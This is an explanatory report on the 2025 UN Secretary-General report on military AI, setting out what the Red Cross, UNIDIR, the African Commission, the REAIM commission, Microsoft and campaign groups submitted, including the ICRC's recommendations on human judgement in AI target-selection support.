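# What the Red Cross, international bodies, campaign groups and researchers told the UN about military AI in 2025

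## How the UN report collected and used outside views

The United Nations' first report on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (A/80/78), is dated 5 June 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres had invited governments that February to describe the opportunities and dangers they saw, and had put the same question to the Red Cross, campaign groups, universities and companies. Guterres's own text takes up eleven of the report's 151 pages, and the rest contains the replies. Annex I has those from 31 states and the European Union, and Annex II has eighteen from the other respondents.

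Military AI covers much more than autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists uses that range from software for commanders to counter-piracy and border security. States added supply, maintenance and training. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), diplomats historically approached military AI through autonomous weapons and have paid more attention to the wider subject only since 2023, at the UN and at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which governments hold outside the UN.

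### The law and the technology

Most of the replies rely on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, particularly three duties of anyone who plans or carries out an attack. Distinction means telling civilians and civilian objects apart from military targets, so a gunner may shell an ammunition depot but not the school across the road. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, such as destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry. Precautions in attack are practical steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target against a second source or waiting until the market beside a bridge has closed.

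An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensor picks up a certain type of radar, then dives on it. An AI decision-support system draws on data such as satellite images, social media posts and phone signals to give people analyses, predictions or recommendations, but a person formally decides. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, names two such tools, "Lavender" and "Gospel", in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, which the United Nations reprints in Annex II. Israel reportedly used both in Gaza to propose targets, which a human technically had to approve.

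Much of the argument in Annex II is about how much that approval is worth. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information casts doubt on it. An analyst shows this bias if, for example, the software marks a truck as hostile, a drone feed on the next screen shows a family climbing out of it, and the analyst approves the strike anyway because the software is usually right.

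States have a chance to catch such problems earlier, through legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to check that a new weapon, means or method of warfare is lawful. For target-recognition software, a reviewer might ask whether it can tell an ambulance from an armoured carrier in the places where the army plans to use it. Performance in those places is hard to judge. In a 2024 report on science and technology, the United Nations warned that conditions in testing and deployment are likely to differ, and that AI in target selection may make it harder to meet the duty of distinction, partly because of unreliable data.

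### What the General Assembly asked for

The consultation stems from the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), better known as resolution 79/239, the Assembly's first resolution on the topic. The Netherlands and South Korea tabled the draft, and more than 60 delegations co-sponsored it. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to its voting record. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had earlier approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In that committee vote, North Korea and Russia voted against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. Russia and Iran still submitted their views to the consultation. The United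 States is not among the 31 states in the first annex.

In paragraph 7 of the resolution, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also asked him to summarise those views in a report, catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals" (suggested rules and principles), and attach the views themselves. In paragraph 8, the Assembly asked him to invite the views of international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civil society, the scientific community and industry, and to include them in the annex in their original language.

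Contributors were steered away from autonomous weapons because a Group of Governmental Experts already discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the Assembly wanted that discussion and the one on military AI to complement each other. The ICRC and several campaign groups wrote about autonomous weapons anyway, because they see the same loss of human control as the problem in both fields.

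### Eight weeks to reply

The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, collected the outside views. On 12 February 2025 it sent out notes verbales, which are formal diplomatic letters written in the third person. UNODA (2025) gave international organisations and the ICRC a deadline of 11 April and set a limit of 30,000 words for all the outside views combined. If too many arrived, the office might ask for executive summaries and publish the full texts on its website. UNODA wrote separately to civil society, scientists and industry on 13 February.

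That left a little over eight weeks to reply, and nine of the eighteen replies in Annex II are dated the day of the deadline. Guterres's staff then had just under eight weeks before the date on the finished report.

Views that came in after 11 April went online only, and UNODA had ruled out an addendum to the printed report. UNODA keeps every submission, whether on time or late, in its Documents Library, including the *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations. Annex II therefore lists only those who answered in time, and an organisation missing from it may have replied later.

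### A summary for states and a reprint for the others

Sections II to VI of the report, which cover opportunities, challenges, proposals, existing initiatives and next steps, draw only on the submissions of states, as Guterres says in paragraph 3. The report does not summarise the outside replies, but prints them one after another from page 94, without comment.

Most of this follows from the resolution, in which the Assembly asked for a summary of the states' views and only for the inclusion of the others. It was also the established pattern. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the previous year's report on autonomous weapons, has the same kind of summary, again built from states' submissions. (That round drew a much larger response. Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, counted 73 states and 33 civil society organisations.)

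Paragraph 7 does not, however, limit the catalogue of proposals to those made by governments. The Secretary-General's staff could have read the request more broadly and included proposals from the ICRC, researchers and campaigners, but they listed only those from states. A reader who skips the annexes will not learn, for example, that two organisations want a worldwide ban on military AI.

Even states are hard to identify in the summary, which attributes positions to "several States" or "some States", or to nobody ("the view was expressed"). To find names, readers have to go through the first annex. Paragraph 34, on human control, is typical. Many states stressed human control and responsibility at all times, and the paragraph also mentions "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Other states found these concepts insufficiently defined. Someone also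 objected that "meaningful human control" could hamper legitimate research or unduly restrict the military use of AI. This dispute bears directly on the ICRC's submission, whose central demand is that human control and judgement be preserved in decisions that put people's lives and dignity at risk.

Many states wanted future discussions to include international organisations, civil society, scientists and industry, but paragraph 48 ends with the remark that decision-making should remain "the sole prerogative of States".

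### Who is in Annex II

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a human rights body of the African Union, is the only entry under international and regional organisations. The European Union is also a regional organisation, but its reply is in the first annex, after those of the states. The ICRC has its own heading. Twelve entries are under civil society, three under the scientific community, and one, Microsoft's, under industry.

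One of the three scientific entries is from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the only UN body that appears in Annex II.

The headings are an unreliable guide to what kind of group sent each reply. AutoNorms, a research project at the University of Southern Denmark whose members describe themselves as academics, is listed under civil society. The same university also appears under science, in a joint reply with Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute and Utrecht University. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is also listed under civil society, although elsewhere in the report the United Nations lists it under "State-led initiatives", as part of the REAIM process.

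Four of the twelve civil society entries came from the Stop Killer Robots coalition and groups connected to it. The coalition sent one, its youth network sent another, and its New Zealand campaign sent a third jointly with Peace Movement Aotearoa. The fourth came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a coalition member, which opened its reply by endorsing the coalition's in full. These four would be expected to agree, so their agreement should not be counted as four independent opinions.

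The UN report shortens three of the entries and points readers to the full texts. They come from the ICRC, an Australian National University project on AI and decisions to go to war, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). The cut to the ICRC's entry is serious because its detailed recommendations on decision-support systems are in an annex that the UN did not print.

Then there are the dates. Five replies to a resolution of December 2024 carry dates from the spring of that year:

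| Reply | Date in A/80/78 |
|---|---|
| ICRC | 19 March 2024 |
| Project Ploughshares | 11 April 2024 |
| Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand | 21 May 2024 |
| WILPF | 24 May 2024 |
| Microsoft | 24 May 2024 |

These dates must be errors. WILPF (2025) dates its reply 7 April 2025 on its own website, and the New Zealand groups mention a 2025 defence plan released "this week". Perhaps somebody carried the dates over from the round on autonomous weapons, held in the first half of 2024, but that is a guess. Anyone citing these replies should use 2025.

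### The Secretary-General's own conclusions

Guterres gives his own views only in paragraphs 55 to 66. He acknowledges that military AI may benefit both armed forces and civilians by making operations more accurate and reducing human error. He considers keeping humans responsible and accountable the main challenge. He welcomes the Assembly's affirmation that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, and adds that important questions about how it applies remain open.

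He is blunter about the use of force. Reported uses of AI in current wars worry him because of their implications for human control and because AI makes it easier to fight in densely populated areas. His strongest words are about autonomous weapons, the one area the Assembly had asked him not to focus on. He says machines with the power and discretion to take human lives are "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant".

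He also urges the nuclear powers to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision on using nuclear weapons. Because AI can lower the barrier to chemical and biological weapons, he calls on states to meet their treaty obligations in full and to keep checking how AI affects those treaties. He wants them to closely examine civilian AI that armed forces might repurpose. He suggests that regional bodies use confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps states take, such as sharing information, to lower the risk of misunderstanding and escalation.

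Guterres's last concern is where states discuss military AI. They have mostly done so outside the UN, and he would like them to do it inside, with help for those that lack the means to take part. He also wants outside organisations involved, because much of the expertise is in companies and universities. In paragraph 66 he recommends that states use the Assembly session that was about to begin to take concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. One later step was a round of informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, for which the campaign group Privacy International wrote the recommendations in *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026).

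UNIDIR had asked for something very close to this in its reply, a UN-led platform with regular dialogue among states. It is unclear whether Guterres got the idea there, because he cites none of the outside replies in his conclusions, and several states had also proposed a dedicated process, such as an open-ended working group. UNIDIR also wrote a briefing note to support states on this subject, so its ideas could have reached him through governments without any record of it. The ICRC and Guterres agreed before the consultation began, as its president and Guterres had jointly called for new rules on autonomous weapons in October 2023.

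## The Red Cross on human judgement and AI that helps choose targets

The ICRC's full reply, *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, dated 11 April 2025, ends with an annex of 16 recommendations for the people who build, review and use AI decision-support systems. The UN did not print the annex. States have given the ICRC a mandate through the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people affected by armed conflict, and it helped develop many of the rules on weapons that it now applies to software. Governments take its interpretations of international humanitarian law seriously but are free to disagree with them.

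The ICRC took up decision support gradually. Its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a 2019 position paper updated in 2021, treats autonomy in weapons as the most urgent matter. In *Algorithms of war*, two ICRC advisers, Stewart and Hinds (2023), then turned to software that supports human decisions, which had received less attention. In 2024 the ICRC published a report on current challenges to IHL, an expert report on computers in military decision-making and, with the Geneva Academy, the results of an expert consultation. Most of the submission's footnotes cite these and other ICRC publications.

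### The legal argument

The ICRC argues that international humanitarian law limits military AI because the rules on weapons and attacks apply whatever technology an army uses. The law doesn't ban military AI or have rules written specifically for it, but chemical weapons and weapons that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately remain illegal even when software guides them.

The ICRC also says that the law binds people, not systems. Whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and remains accountable for that judgement. The ICRC therefore concludes that software may supply facts and estimates for the judgement but cannot replace it.

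Article 57 of Additional Protocol I supports the ICRC's conclusion, though the ICRC cites no treaty article here, only its own 2024 report. The article requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and a commander who merely passes on a program's output has not verified it. The conclusion needs this support because someone could agree that only people have legal duties and still think that a commander fulfils them by trusting a well-tested program, much as a gunner trusts a range table.

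The ICRC also wants legal review to cover decision-support software. Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and the ICRC counts software that influences how an army uses its weapons as part of the method. This would include a program that nominates targets but fires nothing. According to the annex, states must review such software if it belongs to a weapon system or to the process of using one. They should consider reviewing everything else that supports decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. Reviewers must examine the code and its users, including the users' automation bias, and must update the review when the system or its use changes. In the body of the submission, however, the ICRC says only that states "should" review software that affects the use of weapons. It may be unsure how far the existing duty reaches, or the difference may be an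 oversight.

### How a person becomes a rubber stamp

The ICRC worries most that a person will remain part of the decision but stop exercising judgement. The problem starts with data, because AI works best with clear goals and representative examples, which are hard to get in war. An army trains its software on what it knew about the enemy beforehand, but once fighting begins, the enemy changes its habits to be unpredictable. If supplies used to travel in army lorries and now travel in bakery vans, the old data become misleading. The enemy may also plant false signals.

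Users may be unable to spot the resulting errors. With machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from data, it can be difficult or even impossible to see why an input led to a particular output. These programs can also contain hidden biases about age, gender, ethnicity or disability. Armies also link systems together, so one program's errors are passed to the next as input.

People using software to choose targets are in a hurry and under stress, which is when automation bias is strongest. They may launch an attack solely because the software recommended it, acting as "a human rubber stamp", without anyone having assessed whether the attack is lawful.

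The ICRC names no war, army or product in this passage and gives no error rates. It argues from how such software generally behaves and how people act under pressure. This makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how often it occurs. Other contributors cited the reports from Gaza.

### Where the software could spare civilians

The ICRC accepts that careful use of these tools could improve compliance with the law, and it does not want commanders to do without them. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill or injure, and commanders treat the estimate as one source of information when judging proportionality. AI could collect and sort public online information about where civilians are in a city. It could also help with weaponeering, the choice of weapon and method for a particular target, so that a smaller blast is enough.

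The ICRC also suggests building software specifically to protect people, such as a program that tracks groups of civilians and warns nearby troops, or one that recognises a red cross on a roof. This would require data on how civilians live and move, and the ICRC wants states to prioritise research and investment in such data. It asks that data be "ethically sourced" but does not discuss privacy, although a record of where civilians go each day could also help someone looking for targets among them.

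*Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026), a post on the ICRC's blog by an independent legal researcher, explains how forecasts could make the law more demanding. Its example is a strike on an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Without modelling, a commander knows only that the strike will cause a blackout of uncertain length. Software can estimate how long the power will be off, which districts will lose it and the effects on water pumps and hospitals. The legal standard stays the same, but more of the harm is now foreseeable, so a commander who has seen the forecast can hardly claim ignorance later.

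The forecast may look more precise than it is. People in wars improvise repairs and move aid along informal routes that aren't in any database, and a model that lacks this information may leave out serious harm. Geairon also mentions a strike beside a school, where the lasting loss of lessons and shelter is hard to quantify and so easy to underestimate.

### The 16 recommendations

The ICRC calls its list of recommendations preliminary and non-exhaustive. The first, which underlies the others, extends the ICRC's central demand for human control and judgement to decisions that put people's liberty at risk.

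Recommendations 2 to 8 concern design, testing and review. Developers should build screens that do not overload users with information and that let them challenge an output. The data should be reliable and suit the place of use, including its civilians. Both developers and users should work against bias, for example with advisers from varied backgrounds. Tests should simulate enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, and developers should repeat them if the system changes or performs worse than expected in the field. Developers should also tell users about the limits of the tests, for instance that a system has only run in simulation. This group also covers legal review and the development of protective tools.

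Recommendations 9 to 16 are about use. An army should ask whether to use a system at all before asking how, and should then use it only for tasks it has been tested and reviewed for. States need to write doctrine and procedures for it. Users should get training in its weaknesses and in their own tendency to trust it. The remaining recommendations cover checking other sources, detention, the pace of decisions, and reviews after an operation.

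Only six of the sixteen contain a "must" addressed to states, armies or users:

| No. | What must happen | What the same item leaves at "should" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preserve human control and judgement | – |
| 7 | Review systems that are part of a weapon or of the process of using it | Consider reviewing all others used for force or detention |
| 9 | Keep these systems out of nuclear command and control | Assess whether a system suits the task |
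| 10 | Never let them feed weapons that target people autonomously | – |
| 13 | Assess all reasonably available information and never rely on the system alone | – |
| 14 | Make sure that detainees are not worse off | Keep direct contact with detainees |

The ICRC sometimes says "must" where no treaty already requires the step. The duty to look at other available information follows fairly directly from the duty to take precautions. The call to keep AI decision support out of the whole nuclear command system, even when a human makes the decision, is supported only by the ICRC's 2024 report. It goes further than Guterres, who asks the nuclear powers to leave decisions on nuclear use to humans. The ICRC gives little explanation for it in the annex. *United Nations General Assembly First Committee on Disarmament and International Security* (2025), an ICRC working paper for diplomats, lists automation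 and AI among the developments that add to the risk of nuclear use.

The other exclusion closes a loophole between autonomous weapons and decision-support software. An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors pick up with a target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a military vehicle. If decision-support software writes profiles of people, or passes recommendations straight to a weapon that attacks people by itself, no human judges the individual attack at any point. SIPRI (2025) found that the distinction between the two technologies can blur, depending on how armies deploy them. The ban covers only weapons that act "without further human intervention", so it would not apply if an officer simply clicked "approve" on everything. Preventing that would depend on the principle in recommendation 1 and the checks in recommendation 13.

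Tactical patience is an old military practice of holding back to let a situation become clearer. The ICRC suggests slowing down at certain points so that people have time to deliberate. It uses weak wording, saying only that armed forces "should consider how to maintain" tactical patience.

The ICRC lists accountability as one of eight themes, but none of its recommendations deals with it. In the introduction to the annex, the ICRC holds commanders and combatants accountable for their legal assessments, and the reviews after operations could uncover mistakes. But the ICRC does not say who should investigate those mistakes or what records an army has to keep. Such records matter because, as Geairon's post points out, an investigator who later has to establish whether an attack was lawful must trace how the decision-maker interpreted and weighed the software's output.

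### An invented case

In this invented example, an army is fighting over a city, and its software identifies a three-storey building as an enemy command post with 91 per cent confidence. (Numbers in brackets refer to the recommendations.) The software has detected many phones inside, a generator that runs constantly, and cars that stop for a few minutes and leave. In its pre-war training data, this pattern nearly always indicated a headquarters. Since then, the city has lost its electricity, and residents go wherever there is a generator to charge their phones.

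Before the nomination reached anybody, developers should have tested the program on a city whose civilians react to war (5), and retested it once field reports showed poor results (6). The army should also have asked by then whether software can infer what people are doing inside a building (9). Because the outputs lead to strikes, the state was required to carry out a legal review beforehand, which had to include how a tired analyst treats a figure like 91 per cent (7).

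The analyst's screen should show what the figure is based on and how old the data are (2). The latest picture of the cars is nine days old, so she must now check any other information that is reasonably available (13). Drone footage shows families leaving with water cans. A second program predicts three civilian deaths, but it uses the pre-war population register and assumes that the building is a headquarters, so it confirms nothing. The ICRC does not say whether one AI system may serve as the check on another. The building cannot move, so her commander can watch it for another day (15). The commander must then judge personally whether the building is a military objective and, if so, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive (1).

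Even if the commander calls off the strike, the army should review what went wrong and suspend the program until developers have fixed and retested it and lawyers have looked at it again (16). Refusing to wait the extra day would have gone against the ICRC's advice, while bombing the building on the nomination alone would have broken one of its firm rules.

### Objections

Armies want these systems largely because they are fast, and slowing down seems to give up that advantage. The ICRC replies that speed also brings risks of miscalculation and escalation, for soldiers as well as civilians. Stewart and Hinds critically examined the supposed benefits of a faster tempo in 2023. The ICRC's reply is convincing when the target is a building that an army can watch for days, but much less so when it is a rocket launcher that will fire and drive off within minutes. In that case, the "reasonably available"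 information may be little more than what is already on the screen. The recommendations do not distinguish between the two situations. An army also has a strong reason not to pause if it expects that its enemy won't.

The ICRC wants designs that let users understand the causal link between input and output, but it concedes that machine learning may make this impossible. So it asks developers to "maximize" explainability and to deliver outputs that are "sufficiently predictable and reliable". It is stricter about autonomous weapons. In comments on a draft text from August 2026, the ICRC (2026) supported requiring them to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The stricter standard is reasonable because an autonomous weapon acts at once, while a person can check a recommendation before anyone acts on it.

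Users can check a program's output only if they have something to check it against. Some software is attractive because it finds patterns in more phone records than any team of analysts could read, but users may then be unable to explain or confirm the result. Under recommendation 9, an army should probably not use such a program to choose targets, though the ICRC does not say so explicitly.

Some states complained to Guterres that "human control" is too poorly defined. The ICRC describes the conditions under which a person can exercise judgement, such as an output that users can question, training, other sources and time, rather than giving a one-sentence definition. It took the same approach to autonomous weapons in August 2026, when it backed specific measures in the draft that give practical guidance on human judgement and control. This is more useful than a slogan, but it sets no threshold.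 An inspector could not learn from the annex how long a commander must deliberate, or what it would mean if analysts approved 99 nominations out of 100.

### Detention, cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Armies are likely to use AI to help decide whom to detain and to run the camps. The ICRC says only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain someone and for how long, because age, health and other personal circumstances matter. It also wants guards and officials to keep meeting detainees in person, which builds trust and helps reveal problems early. The ICRC uses "must" for this contact in the body of its submission but "should" in the annex.

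The ICRC is more tentative about cyber operations. AI can find weaknesses in software, write the code to exploit them and carry out attacks autonomously, which could damage civilian infrastructure or make a conflict escalate out of control. It can also produce convincing false material that incites violence or disrupts aid work. The ICRC asks states to respect existing law and to consider whether they need further limits.

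The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain, as well as those that target people. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and number of attacks, and could operate only where there are no civilians. As far as feasible, a person would supervise them and be able to switch them off. Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026. They warned that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*.

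### What the ICRC has said since

The ICRC's core demand is still that humans retain control and judgement in decision-support systems. In June 2025 an ICRC representative told a conference that this was "the top of our priorities" (The National, 2025), and the ICRC repeated the principle at the Security Council that September. In its October working paper, it urged states to hold structured discussions on military AI and to draw on its recommendations.

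The Red Cross has become clearer about one limit of its approach, insisting in the same working paper that armies use these systems only within policies that respect IHL. Otherwise, it said, the systems will reproduce unlawful harm faster and on a larger scale. If an army's rules accept too many civilian deaths, accurate software and an attentive analyst will not correct those rules.

The ICRC's tone has also hardened. Its *Frequently asked questions*, a page dated 11 June 2026, opens by stating that new military technologies, including AI, "often increase risks and cause significant harm", whereas the submission mostly described what could go wrong. The page also warns technology companies that, although they and their employees are normally civilian, their infrastructure can become a lawful target. This applies if a warring party uses it to contribute effectively to military action and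 destroying it would give the other side a definite military advantage. A longer version of the page still calls the 16 recommendations preliminary.

In October 2026 the ICRC published *Frequently asked questions* (2026), a page on decision support systems in armed conflict. On 12 November the ICRC (2026) published a statement by its president urging states not to hand the future of warfare over to machines. Twelve days later Spoljaric (2026) addressed the Security Council in *ICRC president*. The full title of the address includes a demand for human control over every "weapon, technology or method of war".

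## UNIDIR, the African Commission, the REAIM commission and Microsoft on how to govern military AI

The ICRC wrote mainly for the people who build, test and use military software. Four other respondents in Annex II dealt more with who should make the rules and how binding those rules should be: the disarmament research institute UNIDIR, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) and Microsoft. All four accept that armed forces will use AI, and none asks for the worldwide ban that two campaign groups want.

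### What counts as military

UNIDIR sent the UN the summary of a longer study, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025). The study starts from the problem that countries do not agree on what the "military domain" is. In some countries the armed forces do little besides fight or prepare to fight. In others they also guard borders, help the police, deliver medicine to rural areas and bring relief after disasters. A face-recognition camera at a border post could therefore be military AI in one country and police equipment in its neighbour.

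Persi Paoli and colleagues sort military work into armed conflict, other operations that require force (such as fighting pirates), support for national security (such as guarding a power station) and assistance (such as search and rescue). The boundary between armed conflict and the other categories matters most to lawyers, because most of international humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. But violence can grow or die down, so a single counter-insurgency campaign may cross that boundary more than once.

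UNIDIR does not think these differences should hold up international talks. It expects more countries to join and trust a framework that can adapt to their circumstances. That flexibility is sensible for a discussion but works less well for a rule, because states that promise to report accidents with military AI have to know whether that term covers the border camera.

### UNIDIR's ten steps

| Step | Who acts | What they would do |
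|---|---|---|
| 1 | UN member states | Set up a UN process on military AI |
| 2 | Regional bodies | Put military AI on their agendas and write measures that suit the region |
| 3 | Regional bodies together | Exchange lessons between regions |
| 4 | Governments | Adopt a national strategy |
| 5 | Governments | Create oversight bodies and review systems repeatedly |
| 6 | Governments and defence ministries | Keep records, report failures and publish what security allows |
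| 7 | Defence ministries and regulators | Set standards for data |
| 8 | Defence ministries and contractors | Manage each system from design to disposal |
| 9 | Defence ministries | Train personnel, including in law and ethics |
| 10 | Armed forces | Update doctrine and rules of engagement |

UNIDIR wants a UN process because governments discuss AI and security in separate bodies that each cover one use, such as cyber operations or autonomous weapons. It fears that malicious actors could exploit the gaps. The process would begin with shared principles, which could build on similar language that states have already agreed on by consensus, for example in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. States could later turn the principles into voluntary norms, perhaps a code of conduct with technical protocols for testing. UNIDIR's model is the UN programme on small arms, which has a separate,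 more technical instrument on tracing weapons.

States would also agree on confidence-building measures. They might give notice of certain exercises with AI-enabled systems, so that neighbours do not mistake them for preparations to attack, or report accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Such reporting would be hard for armed forces to accept, because disclosing a near miss also reveals a system's weaknesses to rivals.

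None of this would stop states from negotiating treaties on particular uses. Persi Paoli and colleagues think a general framework would help, because specialist talks could then keep to their own subject. But a government that dislikes treaties could cite the voluntary framework as a reason not to negotiate one.

The case for the regional steps is that neighbouring states face similar threats and can agree on more specific measures than the whole UN can. UNIDIR held its own regional consultations in 2025, summarised in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026).

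A government can take seven of the ten steps on its own. Step 6 partly fills a gap in the ICRC's recommendations, which do not specify what records an army has to keep. UNIDIR suggests detailed logs of decisions about AI systems, reports of malfunctions up the chain of command, and investigations that include technical experts. It connects these measures to the existing duty to investigate alleged violations of the law of war.

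UNIDIR also wants military rules to make commanders responsible for AI systems "just as with human subordinates". International law holds commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. The comparison is loose because a program cannot commit a crime. An army that adopted this rule would still have to decide what a commander should have known about the software.

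Some of the more concrete advice is for lawyers to review a system during development and again before deployment. Sales of military AI to other governments would come with strict training requirements. Armies would also plan how to retire old systems, partly to keep them away from armed groups.

### Peace as a right of peoples

The African Commission starts from a treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Article 23 gives all peoples a right to national and international peace and security. The UN Charter treats peace mostly as a matter between states. In its reply published by the UN, the Commission argues that if peace is also a right of peoples, then a government has duties to people as well as to other governments. Even a government that never attacks another country has to make sure that the AI it develops or deploys does not contribute to conflict, entrench inequality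 or violate people's rights.

The Commission also insists that people keep legal protection when violence stays below the threshold of armed conflict. Human rights law then governs soldiers, and they may use lethal force only when strictly necessary to protect life, whereas in a war they may generally attack enemy fighters who have not surrendered. Suppose a program lists suspected members of an armed group. An army at war might lawfully use the list as one source for targeting, after checking it, but in peacetime nobody may kill a person for being on it. This difference matters for the operations in UNIDIR's other categories, where armies may well use the same software.

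The Commission wants both institutions and individuals to be held accountable when something goes wrong, and victims to receive redress, which none of the other three replies mentions. It does not say who should pay if an army, a developer and a foreign supplier all contributed to the harm. It does ask for transparency about how military AI is developed and transferred between countries, because victims would otherwise struggle to show that software had played a part.

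Unusually, the reply also covers mining. Military AI depends on cobalt, lithium and rare earth elements, and Africa has large deposits. Article 21 of the Charter gives peoples the right to dispose freely of their natural resources and obliges states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation. Since fights over mines can start or prolong wars, the Commission wants the governance of military AI to cover the supply chain, with strict oversight and a fair share of the benefits. The Commission doesn't say how much of these minerals goes into military AI. Manufacturers also use them in phones and electric cars, so a rule for military AI alone would probably affect only a small part of the trade.

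The Commission also wants countries to share technical knowledge, because a state that lacks it cannot regulate effectively. It mentions GPS jamming that affected flights in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo and armed drones flown by the Islamic State's West African branch.

The argument from Article 23 can apply only to African states, because only they can be parties to the African Charter. For the United States, China and Russia, which have large military AI programmes, the Commission has to rely on the UN Charter, humanitarian law and general human rights law, which it also cites.

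### The REAIM commission and "context-appropriate" judgement

GC REAIM told the UN in April 2025 that it had no concrete proposals yet because its members were still discussing them. It instead surveyed the benefits and dangers of military AI. In places it was more hopeful than the ICRC, suggesting, for example, that military AI in the hands of "responsible actors" may deter aggressors.

The commission supports "context-appropriate human judgement", meaning that the amount of supervision depends on the use. A program that schedules lorry repairs presumably needs less supervision than one that selects targets. For targeting, the commission mentions human oversight of distinction, proportionality and precautions, as the ICRC would want.

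However, the commission then says it thinks ensuring responsibility may require a focus on decisions made while people are still designing and testing the system, because an autonomous machine by definition reduces or removes the human role. Those decisions shape everything that follows, and an investigator should look at them. But a designer cannot know who will be inside a particular building on a particular night. Better design therefore does not replace the legal judgement about the attack itself, which the ICRC wants a person to make.

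The commission also reports that its members discussed an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" to reduce the risk of miscalculation between autonomous systems. The reply does not explain how this would work, but the name recalls the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their warships at sea. A modern version might set the distance that uncrewed boats should keep and how armed forces should signal that a boat has malfunctioned. The members also discussed a body to issue guidelines on testing. Several members wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications altogether, but the reply does not present this as the view of the whole commission.

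The finished report, *Responsible by Design* (GC REAIM, 2025), followed in September 2025. It covers the technology, its life cycle and its consequences for peace and security. Its main idea is in the title. At a UN event on the report, Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR said that responsibility has to be built in deliberately, according to an account by the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), also titled *Responsible by Design*. He added that the report offers states many measures they can take at home.

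The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, discussed how to put such principles into practice, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026). Under the outcome document, published by the Spanish Foreign Ministry, responsibility covers a system's whole life, from planning to decommissioning, and states and individuals remain accountable for what they fail to do as well as what they do. This is close to the commission's approach, and it could make a careless test or a skipped update as relevant to an inquiry as the decision to fire.

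### Microsoft and the critics of technology firms

Microsoft puts cyber defence first among the opportunities, naming its own product Security Copilot. It also says AI should make targeting more accurate and so protect civilians. But it acknowledges serious dangers, such as accidental escalation, biased data and the spread of powerful tools to terrorists, especially through open-source models.

Microsoft asks for rules that are "risk-based, outcome-oriented, and balanced". A risk-based rule would presumably place fewer demands on a program that translates manuals than on one that ranks targets. An outcome-oriented rule might set a maximum error rate and let developers decide how to meet it. Microsoft opposes "overly prescriptive or impractical requirements" and wants governments to build the industry's own measures into international norms. Those measures include voluntary codes of conduct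 and joint red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Microsoft asks for international norms that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable conduct, with monitoring "where appropriate", and for "enforceable accountability structures" when armed forces use AI. But it does not say what conduct is unacceptable or who would do the enforcing. It also does not discuss its own military customers, or what a supplier should do if it learns that a military customer is using its software unlawfully.

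The International Humanitarian Law and Youth Initiative, a civil society respondent, is concerned about this kind of use. It argues that an army used commercial AI models from countries such as the United States in combat in Gaza, although their makers had not designed them for life-or-death decisions. It sees a "troubling rise in the militarization of technology" without clear oversight. The initiative relies on reports by Human Rights Watch, the Associated Press and the campaign group Access Now rather than its own investigation.

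Microsoft's voluntary measures would do little about such a case. Red-teaming can find failures in a program, and disclosure standards help developers fix them, but neither stops a customer from using a working program for a purpose its makers never intended. A code of conduct would have to cover what happens after the sale, including when a company must stop providing the service.

### How binding the rules should be

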